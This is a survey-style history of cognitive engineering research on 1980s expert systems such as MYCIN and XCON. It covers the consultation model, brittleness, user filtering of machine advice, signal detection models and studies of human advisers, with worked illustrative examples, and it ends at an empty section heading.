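# Early cognitive engineering studies of expert systems and intelligent decision aids

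## Expert systems and what their users had to do

Cognitive engineering is the study of how people think at work and how to design machines that suit that thinking. In the 1980s and 1990s, cognitive engineers, along with some physicians and computer scientists, began to study expert systems, which were a new kind of program that gave advice in a narrow field by applying specialist knowledge, often encoded as if-then rules. Companies and laboratories built these programs to diagnose infections, find faults in equipment, check computer orders and interpret measurements from oil wells. While the builders mostly asked whether the advice was right, the cognitive engineers studied how it affected the decisions of the technicians, pilots and doctors who received it. They reported that a program that was usually right could still make those decisions worse.

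In his foreword to a 1984 book on the medical program MYCIN, the AI pioneer Allen Newell noted that people sometimes call the name "expert system" a pun. It means both a program that is expert in some human skill and one that acts as an expert consultant, advising somebody else. In the second sense, the user had a role, though few builders thought much about it.

### How a rule-based program works

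The two main parts of a rule-based expert system are a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and a general inference procedure, which decides which rule to try next and draws the conclusions. Buchanan, in *Expert Systems*, a survey of the technology for NASA, put the separation of the two first among the design principles, because it lets builders add or correct a rule without rewriting the inference procedure.

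MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections, is the standard example. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives one of its rules in both code and English. Roughly, if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is the bacterium Bacteroides. The program grew to about 500 such rules.

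The inference procedure in MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it fetches every rule whose conclusion concerns the organism's identity and checks the conditions of each. If a condition is still unknown, finding it out becomes a smaller goal, and the procedure fetches the rules that bear on that. If the rules cannot supply the missing fact, the program displays a question for the user. If the user cannot supply it either, the program ignores the rule. The order of the questions therefore follows the chain of rules, regardless of what the user is thinking about.

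The 0.6 in the rule is a certainty factor, not a probability. Certainty factors range from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982), in *The Organization of Expert Systems*, describe the certainty factor as a specialist's numerical judgement of how far the evidence supports the conclusion. When a rule's conditions are joined by "and", the program takes the lowest of their values and multiplies it by the rule's own number. If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y*, the combined strength is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), which rises with each new piece of support and never passes 1.

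MYCIN could also explain its reasoning to a limited extent. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a user could type WHY when the program asked a question. The program then printed the goal it was pursuing and the rule it was trying, listing the conditions already established separately from those still open. A second WHY moved one goal up the chain, and HOW showed where an earlier conclusion had come from. These explanations only replayed the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argued that medical rules of this sort are a condensed form of deeper knowledge about disease, and that only the deeper knowledge can justify them. A doctor could therefore learn which rule the program had applied, but had to work out without its help whether the rule suited the patient.

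### A session from first question to recommendation

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods listed the elements of a typical encounter with an expert system. The user starts a session, the machine controls data gathering and offers a solution, the user may ask for an explanation, and the user then acts on the solution or overrides it. This arrangement is called the consultation model.

Suppose a cooling-water pump in a factory keeps shutting down about ten minutes after it starts. The technician on duty has a year's experience, and the plant owns an expert system for diagnosing pump faults. She must first choose whether to rely on what she knows or start a session with the system. She starts a session.

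The program first prompts her to enter whether the pump fails to start or stops after starting. She enters the second. It then prompts her to enter whether the overheat light was on when the pump stopped. She thinks it was, but she was across the room. She can enter a plain "yes" or add a number to show how certain she is (choice 2), and she enters "yes, 0.8".

The next question is whether the motor current is within its rated range. She doesn't know, and to find out she would have to open a cabinet and clip on a meter. She can take the measurement, type UNKNOWN and lose whatever rules depend on it, or type WHY (choice 3). She types WHY and gets a rule. Two of its conditions are already established: the pump stops after starting, and the overheat light is on (0.8). If the motor current is also normal, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the thermal cut-out, the switch that stops a motor when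 it gets too hot, is faulty. The rule seems sensible to her, so she opens the cabinet and measures the current, which is normal.

The last question is about the age of the cut-out, which is seven years. A separate rule gives 0.3 to a fault in any cut-out older than five years. The weakest condition in the main rule is 0.8, so that rule contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and adding the age rule brings the total to 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.75. The screen shows a recommendation to replace the thermal cut-out (0.75), with a worn bearing second (0.2). She can type HOW to see the two rules again (choice 4), and then she has to accept or override the recommendation (choice 5).

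Most of these choices concern how to operate the program. Only the last is a decision about the pump, and she makes it after the reasoning is over. She can never have the program check a fault she suspects, or direct its questions to a different part of the machine.

Suppose that the day before, a delivery crew stacked boxes against the motor's air intake, so the motor really is overheating and the cut-out is working correctly. The program's rules don't cover boxes, so its questions don't either. If she notices the boxes, she overrides the program and moves them. If she is too occupied with the meter and keyboard to notice them, she replaces a good part, and the pump stops again ten minutes later.

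### Why the programs were brittle

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used the word for a program's failure on problems its builders did not foresee.

Some failures came from missing rules. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after Stanford had finished MYCIN, and a doctor who typed in the new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". Users can at least see this kind of failure, and builders can fix it by writing more rules, though this takes work. The best-documented case is R1, later XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check customers' orders for its VAX computers and fill in missing parts. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik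 (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that the 1980 prototype had about 750 rules, while the working product had about 3,500 and had taken more than 50 person-years of effort. About half of the added rules covered new types of machine or new tasks, and most of the rest refined what the program already did.

Unmodelled context is harder to repair because nobody knows in advance what to put in. McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. Bobrow and colleagues traced such gaps to the program's "shallow" knowledge, which linked symptoms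 to diseases and treatments without modelling how a disease causes a symptom or how a treatment works.

Machines are no easier to diagnose than patients. Stefik and colleagues noted that one fault can hide another, that some faults come and go, and that the test equipment may itself be broken. Some diagnostic programs avoided the problem of hidden faults by assuming that there was only one fault. In the pump example, a faulty meter would have misled the technician, as the boxes did.

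All this was dangerous because the programs had no test of their own competence. Bobrow and colleagues observed that rules of this kind often did not specify where they stopped applying. The certainty factor does not guard against this, because it measures how well the answers match the rules, not whether the rules cover the case. The pump program prints 0.75 whether or not the boxes are there. According to Lenat and colleagues, a person whose specialist knowledge runs out can fall back on general knowledge, but the programs had none.

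People disagreed about how much this mattered. McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well as long as the user had common sense and understood the program's limits, and that a physician would presumably know to treat the cholera patient's diarrhoea. Experts he consulted disagreed about whether the program should be sold to doctors. Some would have allowed it if somebody kept the knowledge up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it could not detect its own limits. On either view, the user has to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, a job that later researchers called filtering.

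Users have little to do when the cases are routine and fall within a nearly fixed range. By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 machines, and Bobrow and colleagues reported that the staff who had done the work by hand were more productive and more satisfied. Their article also advised builders to choose bounded, routine tasks and avoid anything that needed much common sense. XCON shows that brittle programs can be useful, but it is weaker evidence about their use by a technician repairing a pump, because people often seek help there when the case is unusual.

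### The market and the accuracy test

Builders had strong commercial reasons to continue regardless. Newell wrote of widespread efforts by entrepreneurs to capitalise on AI research and of the worldwide effects of Japan's Fifth Generation plans, a national programme to build a new kind of computer. Buchanan listed programs at Hewlett-Packard for diagnosing problems in chip-making, at the US Army for planning how to load aircraft, and at the French oil company Elf Aquitaine for freeing drill bits stuck in wells. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, with 97 percent of the papers dating from 1986 or later. Companies seldom publish their failures, so that literature probably overstates the technology's success. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, dates the collapse to the late 1980s, when the bubble of hype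 burst and led to an "AI winter" of reduced interest.

Buchanan reproduced a survey of 86 users of the building tools. The benefits they named included copying and preserving expertise and giving expert advice to inexperienced staff. He explained that troubleshooting programs appealed to firms because the people with the most field experience are often promoted to desk jobs, which leaves the difficult repairs to less experienced technicians. He also thought an expert system made sense where turnover among technicians was high, or where poorly trained people looked after complex equipment. The typical customer therefore wanted the program to be used by someone who knew less than it contained, and who was least able to notice when it was wrong.

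Builders nevertheless judged the programs mainly by how often the program alone was right. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the same 1984 book on MYCIN, gives reasons for testing accuracy first. It divides the life of an expert system into nine steps, from first design to general release, with a formal test of decision quality at step four and a test of whether users find the program acceptable at step five. There is little sense in giving users a program that reasons badly, and a program that passes step four but fails step five must have failed for some reason other than its advice, such as its manner of questioning or an awkward keyboard. This is a reasonable way to isolate a cause, but the chapter reports that many systems never got past step three (informal trial cases), only a few reached step four, and essentially none had undergone a formal assessment at step five. *Performing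 and managing expert system validation* likewise complained that people often confused evaluating a system with checking that its decisions were correct.

Woods argued that the person and the machine together were the system to design and measure. He rejected another assumption of the staged scheme, that good advice and good use are separate, so builders can perfect the advice first and attend to its use later.

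### Who studied the users, and with what evidence

Woods worked at the research centre of Westinghouse, which built nuclear reactors, and was typical of the first group to take up the question. These were human factors researchers, specialists in fitting equipment to the people who operate it, who came from nuclear power, aviation and maintenance. They already knew from automatic control that a person who watches over a machine that usually works must somehow keep enough skill to take over when it doesn't. A second group worked in medical informatics, the use of computers in health care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* acknowledges the problem that puzzled them, which was that MYCIN never went into routine use with patients even though it could explain its reasoning, correct the user's spelling and accept abbreviated answers. A third group, computer scientists who designed interfaces,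 treated the exchange between person and program as something to design in its own right.

The evidence these groups produced is uneven. Some of it is theoretical argument about where the structure of the consultation ought to cause trouble, which can identify a danger but cannot measure how often it occurs. Observers who watched technicians and operators use real programs could describe what people did, including things no designer had planned for, but they usually had few people to watch and no comparison group. Laboratory experiments allow comparison, because researchers can give the same problems to people with different kinds of help, or plant wrong advice and count who follows it. However, the tasks are simplified, and the participants often have less at stake than a working pilot or nurse. Medical trials come closest to measuring the outcome that matters, since they can compare the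 decisions doctors make with and without a program, but a trial that finds no benefit rarely shows why. Some researchers also built prototypes of a different kind of aid, such as a program that criticises the user's own plan. A working prototype shows that such an aid can be built, but a separate test is needed to find out whether it improves decisions.

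## The theoretical argument against the machine as consultant

Woods made the main theoretical argument in his 1985 article in *AI Magazine*. He described a hypothetical consultant, a program built to give answers that are usually correct, and worked out what its design would require of the user. He ran no experiment and tested no particular program. He left readers to judge how many real programs fitted the description, but noted that some did and that commercial pressure favoured building more.

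Woods took his unit of analysis from a paper he had written two years earlier with Erik Hollnagel, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), *Cognitive systems engineering*. They defined a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. People are cognitive systems, and some programs may be. Hollnagel and Woods rejected breaking a man-machine system into parts as an engineer would a mechanism, because each part depends on assumptions about the other. Operators have a mental model of the machine, and designers build a model of the operator into it. Woods treated the person and the expert system as a joint cognitive system, whose performance depends on how the designer arranges the two as well as on how good each is alone.

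### The user as data gatherer and filter

A program that reasons well still needs facts, and somebody has to carry out its recommendation. Designers usually left both jobs to the user instead of automating them. Woods concluded that designers were using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment, rather than connecting the machine to a user.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had raised a similar objection to computers that give operators instructions. If the operator is only a transducer, converting instructions into actions, the computer could just as well drive a more reliable one.

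The program also controls the session. Woods cited earlier human factors research in which machine control of the interaction harmed users and the performance of the whole system. Some designers had noticed that users disliked this. One proposal he quoted would let doctors enter the facts they thought important "even if they are not used internally". Under that proposal, the technician in the pump example could type that boxes were blocking the air intake, but the program would still recommend a new cut-out because it would not use that information.

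The user's other job is to filter the answers, which is harder than it looks because the program often prints a ranked list with numbers instead of a single answer. Woods asked whether the user should act on the most likely item or weight each item's likelihood by its consequences. The pump program gave 0.75 to the thermal cut-out and 0.2 to a worn bearing, but if a worn bearing could wreck the motor, it may be sensible to check the bearing first. Woods added that the methods behind such numbers usually justify only ranking the items. On screen the numbers look like measurements, so a user may read more into the gap between 0.75 and 0.2 than the program's reasoning supports.

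### Responsibility without practical authority

The user is responsible for the outcome and can, in principle, overrule the machine. Woods doubted that this authority meant much in practice, because the user takes little part in the reasoning and can only accept or reject the result. He called the danger a responsibility-authority double bind. Some users would escape it by rejecting every result, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others would never overrule the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

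The technician's incentives could lead to the second response. If she follows the program and the pump fails again, she can point to the recommendation, but if she overrides it and is wrong, there is a record that she ignored correct advice.

Calling in a human specialist doesn't usually create this problem. Woods observed that people who refer a case to a specialist generally hand over authority and responsibility together, so the specialist becomes the main problem solver. With the hypothetical machine consultant, the machine takes over the reasoning but the user remains responsible. Woods cited reports of the double bind with other kinds of decision aid and with automated control, which gave him some grounds for expecting it with expert systems, though he had no figures for those.

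He also quoted a description of chip designers working with a layout program. The program works without letting the engineer intervene, then stops with five wires unconnected. The engineer doesn't know why it put anything where it did and has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

### Losing the skill to filter

Users need expertise to filter out the machine's bad answers, and Woods asked where they would get it. An experienced person might notice that an answer looks odd for that type of problem, or remember that the machine usually goes wrong in that situation. People learn both cues by solving such problems themselves. If the machine now solves them, a new technician may never learn the cues, and an experienced one may forget them.

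Bainbridge had described the same problem in automated factories and cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers did not know how to automate. One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, but the operator now gets less practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

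Bainbridge thought monitoring the computer's decisions was worse still. A company installs the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task". If people must check the details, she argued, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even where these are technically less efficient.

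Explanations might have helped users keep their skills, but Woods had heard commercial developers argue against them. Some feared that a series of rule traces would reveal enough to help a competitor. Others worried that a technician who learned diagnosis from the program would leave and compete with the company.

Some of the evidence on monitoring did not support the pessimists. In a 1989 experiment listed among the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, people doing an air traffic control task had to detect problems that a computer aid occasionally missed. The researchers expected them to be less alert than people working without the aid, but found no support for this. The result weakens the claim that an aid dulls attention during a session, but it is little evidence of whether someone who has followed a program's advice for years can still diagnose a pump without it.

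### Redundant and diverse designs

A careful user might work out her own answer and compare it with the program's. Woods called this a redundant design, by analogy with equipment reliability, because the user and the program do the same job. Two identical pumps protect a plant if one fails at random, but not if a power cut stops both. Similarly, if the technician checks the program's diagnosis using only the facts it asked her to collect, she will miss the boxes too. A diverse design gives the user and the program different information or different ways of working on the problem.

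*The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997) later tested part of this idea. A person and an automatic alarm watched for abnormal states using separate, partly shared or fully shared information. The more their information overlapped, the worse the pair became at telling abnormal states from normal ones, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Redundancy also takes time. Bainbridge mentioned a study by Ephrath in which computer aiding made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

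Woods also objected that the hypothetical consultant was designed on the assumption that the user is incompetent, which he considered "almost always unwarranted". More often, the person and the program each have part of the knowledge the problem requires. Sheridan (1984) had already reversed the roles of the consultation model in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*. In his diagrams, the operator asks the questions and the decision aid answers them, in the role of a research staff. Woods likewise wanted the consultant to serve as a staff member, for instance by criticising the user's plan or warning of side effects.

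He counted the pair as successful only if it performed better than either the person or the machine could alone. He predicted that the hypothetical consultant would not meet this standard, and that the pair might even do worse than the machine by itself.

### Two decision makers in series

That prediction rested partly on signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (how well it can tell a signal from noise) from its response criterion (how much evidence it requires before responding). Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that the theory's measures of accuracy and bias are independent, and that it applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together.

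When a user filters advice, wrong advice is the signal and rejecting it is the response. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong advice the user rejects, F is the share of right advice the user rejects, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A user who rejects 30 percent of wrong advice and 10 percent of right advice has a d′ of −0.52 + 1.28, or 0.76. A d′ of zero means she cannot tell right advice from wrong. If she becomes more suspicious but no better at telling them apart, her criterion shifts and she rejects more of both.

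Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used the theory to model two decision makers in series. An automatic monitor tracks a process and sounds an alarm when the evidence passes its criterion. A human operator, who has other work to do, may then examine the data and confirm or reject the alarm. Both rely on imperfect evidence, and their errors are partly correlated. Designers normally set the criterion to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair, because their joint performance also depends on the operator's workload and monitoring strategy.

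Some invented figures illustrate why. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 checks, 100 of which involve a real fault. With a lenient criterion, the alarm catches 95 faults and gives 495 false alarms. With a stricter criterion and the same sensitivity, it catches 83 and gives 99 false alarms. A builder who worries most about missed faults will prefer the lenient criterion. But if the operator has time to investigate only 200 alarms and can't tell beforehand which are real, she will get through about a third of them under the lenient criterion and find around 32 faults. Under the stricter one, she can investigate every alarm and find all 83 faults it catches.

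Strict alarms are not always better. In Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots steered while watching for traffic conflicts with the help of an imperfect alert. When the alert gave four false alarms for every miss, instead of equal numbers, the pilots complied with it less, but their accuracy and steering improved. Missed conflicts seem to have been the more harmful error in that task. This is consistent with the broader claim that designers have to set the criterion for the human-machine pair, but not with any general rule about which way to move it.

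An alarm is also a much simpler device than an expert system. Woods applied the result to expert systems by arguing that users should treat a machine's output as evidence or testimony to combine with what they know, not as a solution to accept or reject. Tests of graded alarms, which show how likely a problem is, give mixed support to this argument. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found that such displays could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit in using three alert levels instead of two.

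### An illustration of joint accuracy

The filtering problem can be put into a short formula. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the machine is right, *a* the share of right advice the user accepts, and *r* the share of wrong advice the user rejects. Let *s* be the user's chance of solving the problem after rejecting wrong advice, and *t* the chance of doing so after rejecting right advice. Then:

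Joint accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*·*s* + *p*·(1 − *a*)·*t*

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the pump program diagnoses 900 of 1,000 faults correctly. The technician accepts 810 of the right answers and rejects 90, but solves half of those 90 herself, which adds 45. She also rejects 30 of the 100 wrong answers and solves half of those 30, which adds 15. The pair gets 870 right, or 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the machine alone.

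She corrected 15 of the machine's errors and changed 45 of its correct answers to wrong ones. In general, the pair beats the machine only when (1 − *p*)·*r*·*s* is greater than *p*·(1 − *a*)·(1 − *t*). This is difficult when the machine is accurate, because she has few errors to catch and many correct answers to reject by mistake.

The next table keeps the machine at 0.90 and changes the user.

| User | Right advice accepted (*a*) | Wrong advice rejected (*r*) | Success after rejecting (*s* = *t*) | Joint accuracy |
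|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | n/a | 0.900 |
| The technician above | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.870 |
| Same sensitivity, less suspicious | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.896 |
| Better at spotting errors | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.915 |
| Better at solving problems alone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.906 |

Telling the technician to trust the program more makes the pair perform almost as well as the program alone. For the pair to perform clearly better, she has to improve at spotting errors or diagnosing pumps, and Woods and Bainbridge feared she would lose those abilities.

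Whether the technician's checking helps depends just as much on the machine's accuracy. With her original figures, she improves on the machine only when it is right less than 75 percent of the time. A brittle program might be right on 90 percent of its builders' test cases but far less often in a factory where people stack boxes in front of motors, so testing the program alone can't show whether her checking helps.

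A success rate of 0.87 is not obviously a failure, either. If the technician working alone would solve about half the faults, the program has helped her a great deal. Wickens and Colcombe describe the same pattern in earlier studies of highly reliable aids, in which people did better with the aid than without it, but not as well as if they had depended on it completely. A plant manager could reasonably be pleased with that result, even though it would fall short of Woods's standard.

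### The case for trusting the machine

If a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone, removing the person improves the result, and psychologists had been collecting evidence for doing so since the 1950s. In 1954, Paul Meehl compared clinical judgement with statistical prediction across about 20 studies, and the statistical method did at least as well in every one. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl cited a later analysis of 136 studies, no more than 5 percent of which favoured the clinicians.

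Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl updated the case in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, published in Science in 1989. They also considered the compromise of showing clinicians the statistical result and letting them override it. In one study they described, a rule for detecting brain damage from intelligence tests was right in 83 percent of new cases. Clinicians with the same data were right in about 60 percent. Clinicians who also saw the rule's answers did better, but reached 75 percent at best. Dawes and colleagues accepted that a clinician may know of some rare fact that makes the rule irrelevant, but objected that clinicians find far too many such exceptions. In terms of the formula, *a* is too low, and *r* and *s* are not high enough to make up for it.

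This argument is a serious challenge to Woods because it rests on his own warning, that the pair may do worse than the machine, but leads to the opposite conclusion. It is most convincing where a rule has been tested on many similar cases with known outcomes. Few expert systems had been tested this way, and expert systems were also brittle. Even a good statistical rule needs somebody to supply the facts, and in at least one of the early comparisons those facts were the impressions of psychiatric staff. Woods also thought an automated decision system was reasonable for dangerous work, and that a redundant design might be suitable where the problem was human inconsistency or lapses of memory.

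System builders had a more practical objection. They thought their programs already gave good advice and the main obstacle was getting people to use it. Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe, who worked on medical expert systems, wrote in a line Woods quoted that "excellent decision making performance does not guarantee user acceptance". They proposed adding useful functions to the same program, such as data-entry forms and standard reports, to give doctors more reason to use it. The worked example partly supports them, since a technician who accepted all the machine's advice would raise the score from 0.87 to 0.90. Woods replied that poor acceptance often results from a bad fit between user and machine, such as leaving the machine in control. Persuading people to accept more advice also makes them accept more wrong advice, which is tolerable only if the machine's errors are rare and do little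 harm. The formula does not account for the severity of errors, so a needless spare part and a patient's death each count as one.

### Deductions and claims that needed data

Parts of Woods's argument follow from the design alone. If the program chooses every question, the user can't direct it to the boxes. If the user can only accept or reject an answer, she can improve on the machine only by rejecting wrong answers and finding better ones. Sorkin and Woods's result about the alarm's criterion is also a deduction, though it applies to a real control room only as far as their model resembles one.

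Whether real pairs do worse than their machines is an empirical question. The answer depends on *a*, *r*, *s* and *t*, which no one can work out from a diagram, and on how accurate the machine is in ordinary use. The double bind and the loss of skill are predictions about behaviour, and a workplace with good training or sensible managers might avoid both. Woods acknowledged that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. *ATMS Human Factors Experiments*, a later American programme of research on traffic control centres, found that operators were not good at finding errors in computer-generated plans for roadside message signs. That suggests a low *r* for one task, but it does not show how much correct advice the same operators would have rejected.

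For evidence of what good advice looks like, Woods turned to people advising other people, chiefly Coombs and Alty's studies of university computer advisers.

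## Studies of how human experts give advice

In the 1970s, most university researchers ran their programs on a shared computer and could ask an adviser at the computer centre for help. The adviser did the job that the program does in the consultation model. Alty and Coombs studied these advisory services and described them in two 1980 articles, the second of which dealt with the conversations between advisers and researchers.

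### Control at the advisory desk

According to Woods, who summarised the two articles, advisers kept firm control of the unsatisfactory sessions. They asked the user for particular facts, thought about them and offered a solution, but said little about how they had reached it. They usually solved a problem, but often one that was only similar to the user's real problem, because they had done little to help the user work out what that was.

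Suppose a historian's program for sorting parish records stops because it has run out of storage. The adviser asks for the error code and the file size, then tells her to apply for more storage. She does, and the program runs. But the adviser never asked why she was sorting the records. She only wanted to find families who appear in two parishes, and the computer centre already has a program that compares two lists.

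In the more successful sessions, an experienced computer user with a job to do consulted a specialist in the local system. The two shared control while they identified the important facts and used them to define the problem better. Each also had to learn about the other's field. In the example, the adviser would need to know a little about parish records, and the historian a little about what the computer centre offered.

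The advisers presumably had the common sense that McCarthy found missing from MYCIN, yet some of their sessions went badly. If that was because the advisers controlled the conversation, a less brittle program that asked all the questions would have the same problem.

However, the comparison doesn't establish that control was the cause. The users in the better sessions were also more experienced, and they may have got better advice because they could describe their problems and understand the replies. Advisers may also take control because a beginner has little to contribute. Experience did change the value of other kinds of help. *An overview of on-line assistance* (Wasson and Akselsen, 1992) describes a 1984 study by Houghton in which on-screen documentation improved the performance of experienced users and harmed that of inexperienced ones. Woods did not report how many sessions went well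 or badly, or who judged them.

### Negotiating the problem and the answer

In a 1982 paper, Martha Pollack, Julia Hirschberg and Bonnie Webber analysed transcripts of a radio phone-in programme on which callers asked an expert for financial advice. They described the calls as negotiations in which both parties had goals and strategies. The caller and the expert had to settle what the problem was, and then find an answer that the caller could understand and accept. They concluded that an expert system should let the user direct the dialogue, and should take the user's goals and expectations into account when interpreting or replying to a statement.

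*Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts* (Finin and colleagues, 1986) reproduces a short exchange about tax that illustrates this kind of negotiation. An adviser tells a client to file as a single person. The client is surprised, because he is married. The adviser explains that the client wasn't married during 1984, the year the return covers.

The client brought up a fact that the adviser hadn't asked for and learned why it makes no difference. If the adviser had been thinking of the wrong year, the same objection would have exposed the mistake before the client filed anything. A doctor who typed WHY into MYCIN could not reply that the rule had overlooked something.

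Finin and colleagues argued that a responsible person won't accept advice without some chance to question it. In their examples, a house buyer asks what an "engineering inspection clause" is, and a saver restates a recommendation in his own words to check that he has understood it. Another client asks what would happen if he postponed his wedding until 1 January. The consultation model gave users little opportunity to change the problem in this way.

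People also have to work out what they mean by the words they use. In a medical interview quoted by Finin and colleagues, a patient reports bleeding and "some diarrhea". The doctor asks several questions about when it started before asking what the patient means by diarrhoea. The patient then says that it wasn't diarrhoea and that it is hard to describe. A program that displayed "Does the patient have diarrhoea?" would have received a "yes", and its reasoning, though correct, would have started from a false premise.

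Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, drew on sociologists' studies of conversation to explain how people recover from such misunderstandings. A listener has a chance to speak at the end of roughly every clause, so either person can pause the main discussion to sort out a difficulty and then resume it. On most computer systems of the time, the user couldn't interrupt while the program was displaying a question, and the program then waited indefinitely for an answer. Gilbert also sorted the answers people give each other into 20 types, including definitions, examples and accounts of method. Typical expert systems could supply four of them: a classification of the case, a recommendation, and the replies to HOW and WHY.

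Hutchby (1995) pointed out that a call to a radio advice line involves four parties: the caller, the expert, the programme's host and the audience. The expert has to deal with the caller's own case while also being useful to everyone listening, so some of the explanation may be for the audience. Callers also have only a few minutes with the expert and can't go away, try something and come back. The calls are good evidence that people can negotiate advice, but a poor guide to how much negotiation a technician would want while repairing a pump.

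### What people wanted from a diagnostician

Alison Kidd's work in the mid-1980s on the consultative role of expert systems focused on diagnosis, which she thought lacked any clear theory of advice-giving. Builders of expert systems had studied how experts find faults, but knew much less about what people want when they take a fault to an expert. Kidd examined naturally occurring consultations to find out.

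Wasson and Akselsen report three general conclusions from this work. The people seeking help cared much more about how to fix the problem than about detailed reasoning about its cause, and they generally accepted the expert's diagnosis. They took an active part and seemed to want to negotiate the solution. Many had already thought of a remedy and only wanted the expert to evaluate or explain it.

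A consultation program was badly suited to such a person. Suppose the pump technician already plans to reset the thermal cut-out and run the pump at half speed until morning, and wants to know if that is safe. The program asks its usual questions and recommends a new cut-out. None of those questions covers her plan, so the program can't warn her that running the pump slowly will also slow the motor's cooling fan.

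If, as Kidd's first conclusion states, people accept the diagnosis and negotiate only over the remedy, they may not challenge a confident but wrong diagnosis. Accepting a human expert's diagnosis may be sensible, since the expert can usually notice when a case is strange. Accepting one from a program that can't recognize strange cases would be more dangerous.

Other studies supported the third conclusion. Wasson and Akselsen cite Aaronson and Carroll, who found that users often asked advisers to verify their own ideas about a solution. But users do not always ask about the right thing. In *Information sought and information provided* (1985), Martha Pollack used transcripts of people asking an expert for advice about computer mail. Most of the answers explained how to carry out some action, but sometimes the expert ignored the literal question and addressed the goal that seemed to lie behind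 it.

An expert who does this takes control of the exchange, apparently to the user's benefit, since the user may have no other way to learn about something useful. Gerhard Fischer and his colleagues found that people used only about 40 percent of what complex software could do, partly because they didn't know the other features existed and so couldn't ask for them. The historian, for example, could not have asked for a list-comparing program she had never heard of. If users led every session, they could therefore miss useful programs like this one.

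McKendree and colleagues taped several hours of a personal-computing consultant's work and distinguished four roles. The consultant told people what information was available, defined terms, directed them to a suitable source or method for a complex problem, or helped them structure a problem they understood poorly. According to Wasson and Akselsen, McKendree and colleagues suggested that a well-designed interface to ordinary documentation could handle the first two roles, but that the other two would require the user and the adviser to solve the problem together. The tapes covered only one consultant, but the distinction is a useful check on the idea that all good advice is a joint investigation, since some requests, such as for the name of a command, can be answered without discussing the user's goals.

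### Coombs and Alty's alternative paradigm

In *Expert Systems: An Alternative Paradigm* (1984), Coombs and Alty proposed a different kind of program. They argued that industry had taken up fewer expert systems than their promoters expected because the programs solved well-defined problems, which people seldom ask human experts to do. More often, an expert helps another expert understand a problem that lies where their two fields meet, and this is closer to teaching than to problem solving.

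Coombs and Alty therefore based their design on guided discovery, a teaching method in which learners work things out for themselves with some support. The program would provide knowledge about the field, procedures for applying it to a concrete problem, and an adviser that judged how well the user was doing and commented on strategy. It would ask users to write their own explanations, which would make them apply what they knew and show where they had misunderstood something. Their prototype, MINDPAD, dealt with the programming language Prolog.

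For the pump, such a program would prompt the technician to explain why the cut-out had tripped. She might write that the motor was too hot but be unable to say why, since the current was normal. The program could remind her that a motor also gets hot when it loses its supply of cooling air. It would need information about airflow but not about boxes, because she could go and look. The main attraction of the design is that the user can supply facts the builders never thought of, so a gap in the program's knowledge does less damage.

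The disadvantage is that the technician has a pump to repair and may not want a lesson. John Carroll and his colleagues called this the "production paradox", in which people want to use a computer to get a job done and won't invest time in learning skills that would help them do it better. Kidd's advice-seekers seem to have had similar priorities, since they were more interested in remedies than causes. A person studying Prolog has already decided to spend time learning it, so even a successful MINDPAD would have been weak evidence about repair work. The proposal makes most sense for people who will meet the same kind of problem repeatedly, or whose problem is still too vague for anyone to solve.

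### From human advisers to programs

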